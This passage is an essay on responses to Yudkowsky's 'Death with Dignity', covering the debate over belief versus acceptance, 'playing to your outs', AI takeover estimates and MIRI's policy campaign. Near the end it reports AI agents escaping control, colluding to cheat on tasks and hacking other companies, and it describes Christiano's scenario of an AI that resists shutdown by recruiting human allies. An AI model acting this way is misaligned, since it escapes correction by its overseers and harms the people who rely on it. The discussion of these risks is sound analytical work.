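Long before this dispute, the philosopher of action Michael Bratman argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that people often reason from claims they accept for a particular purpose and do not necessarily believe. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, quotes his four contrasts between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at truth, does not vary with context, is not normally under direct voluntary control, and should fit with a person's other beliefs. Acceptance can respond to practical pressures, vary with context, and be a matter of choice, and what a person accepts in one context need not fit with what they accept in another. In Bratman's example, the subcontractors on a building project each quote a range of prices, and a careful planner budgets as though every job will cost the top of its range. In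 another standard example, a defence lawyer accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty.

In the same way, the researcher in the two-world example could accept the moderate world while designing a project, and go back to a 10% estimate when advising a government on the risk. This distinction answers the logical part of Yudkowsky's charge. It also limits the problem of stacking, because five researchers could each accept a different 30% assumption for their own project without any of them planning for the 0.24% world in which all five hold. It doesn't help a single researcher who builds all five assumptions into one plan.

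But acceptance has limits. Lennertz points out that people cannot accept, for example, that gravity does not apply to them, and argues that someone who keeps switching what they accept becomes too divided to deliberate and act. More importantly, Bratman's distinction shows only that a person can act on a claim without believing it. It does not show that people reliably keep the two apart, and the debaters' beliefs moved even though they only had to argue a case. It would help a planner to write down the original probability and return to it regularly. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and think through what they would do if those turned out to be wrong.

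A short LessWrong summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, explains why Yudkowsky might prefer dignity to hope. It describes someone who cares about survival, thinks nothing they can do gives it a decent chance, and is tempted to do nothing. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could also persuade themselves that something they do will make survival likely, or change their goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival. Changing a goal and changing a belief can both lead to bad decisions, but on the summary's reading, Yudkowsky thinks the false belief is worse. Beliefs are connected by inferences, so an error about one's chances spreads into predictions about AI and then into other choices.

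This seems right about false hope, but adopting a new goal can also do damage, because somebody who maximised expected log odds would turn down some gambles that improve humanity's overall chance. The summary also leaves out the answer open to defenders of the leverage argument, who can keep both the honest estimate and the original goal and change only which worlds they prepare for.

### Lies and broken rules

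The same reasoning can affect what people tell others. The questioner, for example, proposed exaggerating the hope to gather resources. Yudkowsky replied that liars lose the trust they would need when a real chance appears. This reply is strongest if the lies are likely to be discovered, or if the liars' supporters will need accurate beliefs to help. He also doubted that people who deceive others in this way are usually honest with themselves, but he gave no evidence for this.

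There might be a case for breaking an ethical rule if it would save the world, but Yudkowsky expected that no such act would. A person who broke the rule would still have done something wrong, and almost certainly achieved nothing by it. He also thought desperation could make a bad scheme look good. Someone who searches through enough schemes may settle on the one whose faults are hardest to see, so he resolved in advance to distrust any scheme found this way.

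This argument depends on the schemes failing, and Yudkowsky did not say he would refuse a plan that would save the world. One commenter wanted to adopt rule-breaking strategies if they improved the odds by even 1 in 100,000, and suggested halting the supply of semiconductors to buy time. Another replied that most people misjudge such small effects and often get wrong even whether a plan helps or hurts. A plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping is worse than nothing if it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing equal harm, and nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to tell. The first commenter admitted to being poorly calibrated below 1%.

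A third commenter suspected that talk of unintended consequences can hide simple discomfort with breaking rules. People easily stop looking for further effects, good or bad, once they reach the conclusion they wanted. Yudkowsky worried about such motivated reasoning in people with desperate schemes, but it can also affect people looking for a reason to refuse. The commenter still thought the rules useful, because they have held up over time and breaking them often does harm that anyone could foresee.

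## "Playing to your outs" and what still divides the sides

Jeffrey Ladish, a computer-security specialist, agreed with most of what Yudkowsky wanted people to do but disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he took an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Eli Rose, who had discussed Yudkowsky's post with Ladish, pointed out that players who are far behind usually lose if they only try to limit the damage. They do better to work out which draws could save them and plan for one of those, even if it is unlikely.

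Suppose a player has 30 cards left in the deck, including two Fireballs that deal 5 damage each, and the opponent has 8 life. The player's only creature can attack, which brings the opponent down to 5, but then the player will draw only one more card before losing. Or the creature can block and die, which gives the player an extra turn and a second card. After an attack, one Fireball is enough to win, and the chance of drawing it is 2/30, or 6.7%. Blocking feels safer, but the player would then need both Fireballs, and the chance of that is 2/30 × 1/29, or 0.23%. Somebody playing to their outs attacks, which raises the log odds of winning by about five bits, and still expects to lose 14 games out of 15.

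### The same strategy with a different mindset

Ladish accepted that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. "I think the strategy is identical," he wrote, but he objected to the mindset. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and no longer fighting, and a Magic player as careful and engaged. The player knows that most possible games end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish also rejected Yudkowsky's advice not to get one's hopes up. Thinking about a glorious future helped him get up in the morning, and he saw no conflict between hope and an honest view of the odds.

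He added some safeguards. People have to find a real out before they can play to it, which might mean spending most of their time searching for alignment strategies, exceptional researchers, or policies that would buy time. Someone without an out should keep looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to one. He also didn't want anyone to bet on a particular clever scheme.

He also distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to survive. He expected any viable plan to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others would probably not come together in time. Suppose the overall chance of survival is 1%. If every route to survival depends on a certain step, doubling that step's chance of success raises the overall chance to 2%, and the researcher need not be optimistic about the other steps. But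 if routes that need the step account for only a tenth of the 1%, the same work raises it to 1.1%. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because a researcher who can imagine only one route will think every step on it is necessary.

### Outs that nobody has listed

Magic players can know exactly what is in their decks, and several commenters thought this made the comparison misleading. Suppose the deck also contains four copies of a healing card that the player has forgotten. If the player blocks, drawing any one of them would keep the player alive with an even chance of winning. The chance of drawing at least one copy in two draws is 25%, so blocking gives about a 13% chance of winning, nearly twice the chance from attacking. A player who plays to the two outs they remember would attack and miss the better chance.

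Another commenter noted that one of a player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play is usually better than gambling on a particular card. Yudkowsky's own situation is close to this, since he hopes mainly that some part of his model is wrong. A third commenter compared the work that seemed most promising to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are. On this view, dignity is useful because people can often tell which of two plans is saner even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%. The commenter would have preferred Ladish's advice if people had real outs and knew how to play to them.

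Some objections were about how people would use the slogan. One critic imagined a hundred people without shared leadership all playing to their outs, and expected their efforts to conflict. The phrase gave this critic the illusion of having a strategy without directing attention anywhere useful. Another pointed out that in many games the worst win is better than the best loss, which may not be true in life. A drastic measure might be justified if it raised humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but not if it raised it by 0.02%, and people who think only about winning may not check how large the increase is.

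Ladish replied that he knew of no outs. He was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. He thought too few people were trying to make good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation. Ladish's critic answered that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many helpful ones.

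Ladish's description of his own work sounds a lot like Yudkowsky's general preparation for an unknown miracle, which supports Ladish's claim that the strategies are the same. So for careful readers, the choice of slogan is mostly a matter of temperament, and Ladish was not very confident that his slogan would suit people unlike him. One commenter thought a person could first absorb the warnings in "Death with Dignity" and then think in terms of outs from day to day.

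### Acting as if alignment were easy

Within about a year, a researcher on LessWrong was using the phrase for exactly what Ladish had disclaimed. The researcher urged others to keep working on "hard" alignment, the problem as MIRI had traditionally understood it, in which powerful AI agents by default pursue things nobody wants and destroy everything of value. "Easy" alignment covered any view on which part of this picture is wrong and survival is more likely. The researcher described people as "playing their outs" when they act as if alignment is easy because everyone is doomed otherwise, and considered this a mistake, though not an unreasonable one. A commenter who had opposed Ladish's slogan from the start said this use of it was the reason.

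The researcher also used the leverage argument, but thought the hard world likely enough, and a plan for it workable enough, to justify continuing. In the earlier example with a 90% hard world and a 10% moderate one, the moderate-world project did far more good because the chance of survival in the hard world started at only 0.1%. If it started at about 2%, the two projects would do equal good. At 5%, the hard-world project would add 4.1 percentage points to overall survival, against 1.7 for the other. So people can agree on how likely the hard world is and still choose different projects, because they disagree about the chance of surviving it.

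One commenter replied that nobody needed to play to an out, because the easy world seemed to be the real one. The commenter cited pretraining from human feedback, in which developers use scores based on human preferences while a model is first learning from text, instead of correcting it afterwards. The commenter argued that this method works better with more data, and that a model cannot manipulate the people whose values it is learning, because developers choose the data in advance. Another participant thought the technique was promising but asked what would happen when developers later used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to turn such a model into an agent.

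That question has become more pressing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, coordinated to cheat on tasks, and hacked other companies. These incidents make it harder to cite the good behaviour of existing systems as evidence that alignment is easy, though they do not test the commenter's favoured technique. Somebody who believes the easy world is the real one disagrees with Yudkowsky about the odds, and is not betting on a world they find comforting but unlikely.

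### How bad the odds are

Much of the alarm in 2022 came from readers who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement more than their own. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, argued against such deference, saying people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has long studied the subject. By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky had predicted that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making an AI that rewrote its own code and transformed the world within weeks, without much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated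 content, and Garfinkel thought AI progress since then had fitted Hanson's side better.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. His evidence shows that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident before, but not that the present forecast is wrong. Duncan Sabien of MIRI has since defended Yudkowsky by saying that his guesses about how AI would develop were never essential. Yudkowsky's comparison is that a person can be sure a chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves. A critic replied that getting from "hard to make safe" to "everyone dies" takes more detailed knowledge of real AI systems.

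A reader's estimate can depend heavily on how much they defer to Yudkowsky. Suppose nine experts each put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A reader who weights all ten equally gets 28%, while one who gives Yudkowsky half the weight gets about 60%. Both estimates are near the steep part of the logistic success curve, far from where Yudkowsky placed humanity.

Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's best-known opponents on these questions, has become much more worried about the near future. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He thought the chance was roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the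 US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his figure is not an estimate of extinction, because humanity could survive a takeover.

A week later, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the coming year in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano put the risk of takeover nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that a superintelligence built in a race would have a more than 30% chance of taking over. That is alarming, but it leaves a much better chance of success than Yudkowsky does.

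Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). His estimate resembles Christiano's coin flip, but it also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence in that time. Soares and Yudkowsky are far more certain about what would happen if someone did. Christiano puts humanity's odds near even if development continues at full speed, and effort counts most when the odds are near even. Someone who agrees with him therefore has good reason to work hard without either slogan.

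### Whether survival requires dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that success without dignity was possible. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups concerned about one stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He did not think humanity was stuck at the bottom of the success curve.

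Karnofsky's hopeful story has two stages. In the first, developers build systems of roughly human ability, which might be fairly easy to align. They could train some AIs to look for danger in others, attack their own systems to find faults, and perhaps train models on their internal states to discourage dishonesty. In the second, aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do alignment research, improve computer security, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough for governments to act. Karnofsky granted that every part of this could fail. He also thought the outlook was most favourable if models learned mostly by predicting text, with little reinforcement learning. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, as he guessed they might, which makes the first stage look less safe than it did.

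He supported his view by arguing that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, citing smallpox eradication and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. He thought that badly flawed efforts could still succeed, just as a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria.

An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same untidiness in 2026. The essayist argued that a civilisation on course to solve alignment would look like the Apollo programme, with engineers running simulation after simulation and planning for remote possibilities. Instead, companies spend more than a hundred times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. Cryptographers spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, but AI companies plan to have AI solve alignment by methods nobody has yet worked out.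 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions. The essayist did not see how anyone who knew all this could put the risk of extinction below 25%.

Both positions are consistent with the same odds of survival, such as 40%, and the essayist agreed that humanity might survive through luck. The two sides disagree about how much we can infer about the outcome from a careless process. Karnofsky's examples are weaker than they look, because public health workers could try again after a failed smallpox campaign, and nobody would be left to record a case in which humanity failed to survive. The avoidance of nuclear war is a closer match, but it is one case. Apollo, the opposing example, shows only that careful work can succeed, and less careful work has also solved many problems.

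This disagreement affects which outs people look for. Karnofsky thought many modest things could help, including good relations with regulators and a better public reputation. He suspected some people preferred to wait for a brilliant idea because they disliked such work. Someone persuaded by the 2026 essay might instead conclude that the most important out is getting companies and governments to take the problem far more seriously.

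### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI itself has moved towards that last aim. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. Soon afterwards he told an interviewer that he had thought governments very unlikely to agree until friends told him people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea. He said it seemed "to lack dignity to not even try" to say what ought to be done. He still expected everyone to die, but when asked about the worlds where humanity survives, he listed several "Hail Mary passes" (desperate attempts unlikely to succeed), including trying to make people more intelligent.

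At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, while the public and policymakers had reacted better than they expected. They called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan they knew of was even less likely to work. One MIRI researcher disagreed, arguing that the organization's greater strength was still research, especially technical work that could support regulation.

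An international halt is an out in Ladish's sense, a specific but improbable way to win. MIRI chose it because the alternatives looked worse. MIRI's leaders also think that alignment research needs more time than it has, so they see a halt as a step that almost every success requires. Ladish thought work on such steps was legitimate. The campaign also counts as dignity in Yudkowsky's technical sense if it helps at all, and his remark to the interviewer suggests that he saw it that way. MIRI says the plan will probably fail, which meets his demand not to pretend. The off switch is closer to general preparation because it could be useful after many kinds of warning.

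The episode fits Yudkowsky's prediction that hope would come from an unexpected direction, but it gives less support to his idea that one can prepare for such a surprise. In 2021 he wanted the ability to run large projects in secret, whereas the opportunity that came called for speaking in public to audiences MIRI had mostly neglected.

MIRI's tone has changed too. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, but that the situation is "not hopeless" because people can still stop it from being built. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds." A year later Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away copies "in celebration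 of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". This is much closer to Ladish's mindset than to the 2022 advice about hope, although Yudkowsky and Soares have not become optimists.

It is harder to tell whether the campaign is working. MIRI has reported more productive conversations with members of the US Congress and has drafted an international agreement, but governments have not agreed to a halt. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign against the race to superintelligence. The forum user rcc complained in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the campaign's video neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it might cause extinction. If newcomers cannot follow the argument, the advertisement may add very little to the chance of a halt.

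Timing is another difficulty. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano warned in one of his Toronto lectures that a capable AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure who had caused the crisis. A government would therefore have to use an off switch before such a system existed. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano now wants a pause in which companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which might take six to twelve months. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks as a private citizen, and he admits that few people share his view. MIRI wants a much longer halt, but both he and MIRI would begin by asking the leading companies to stop.
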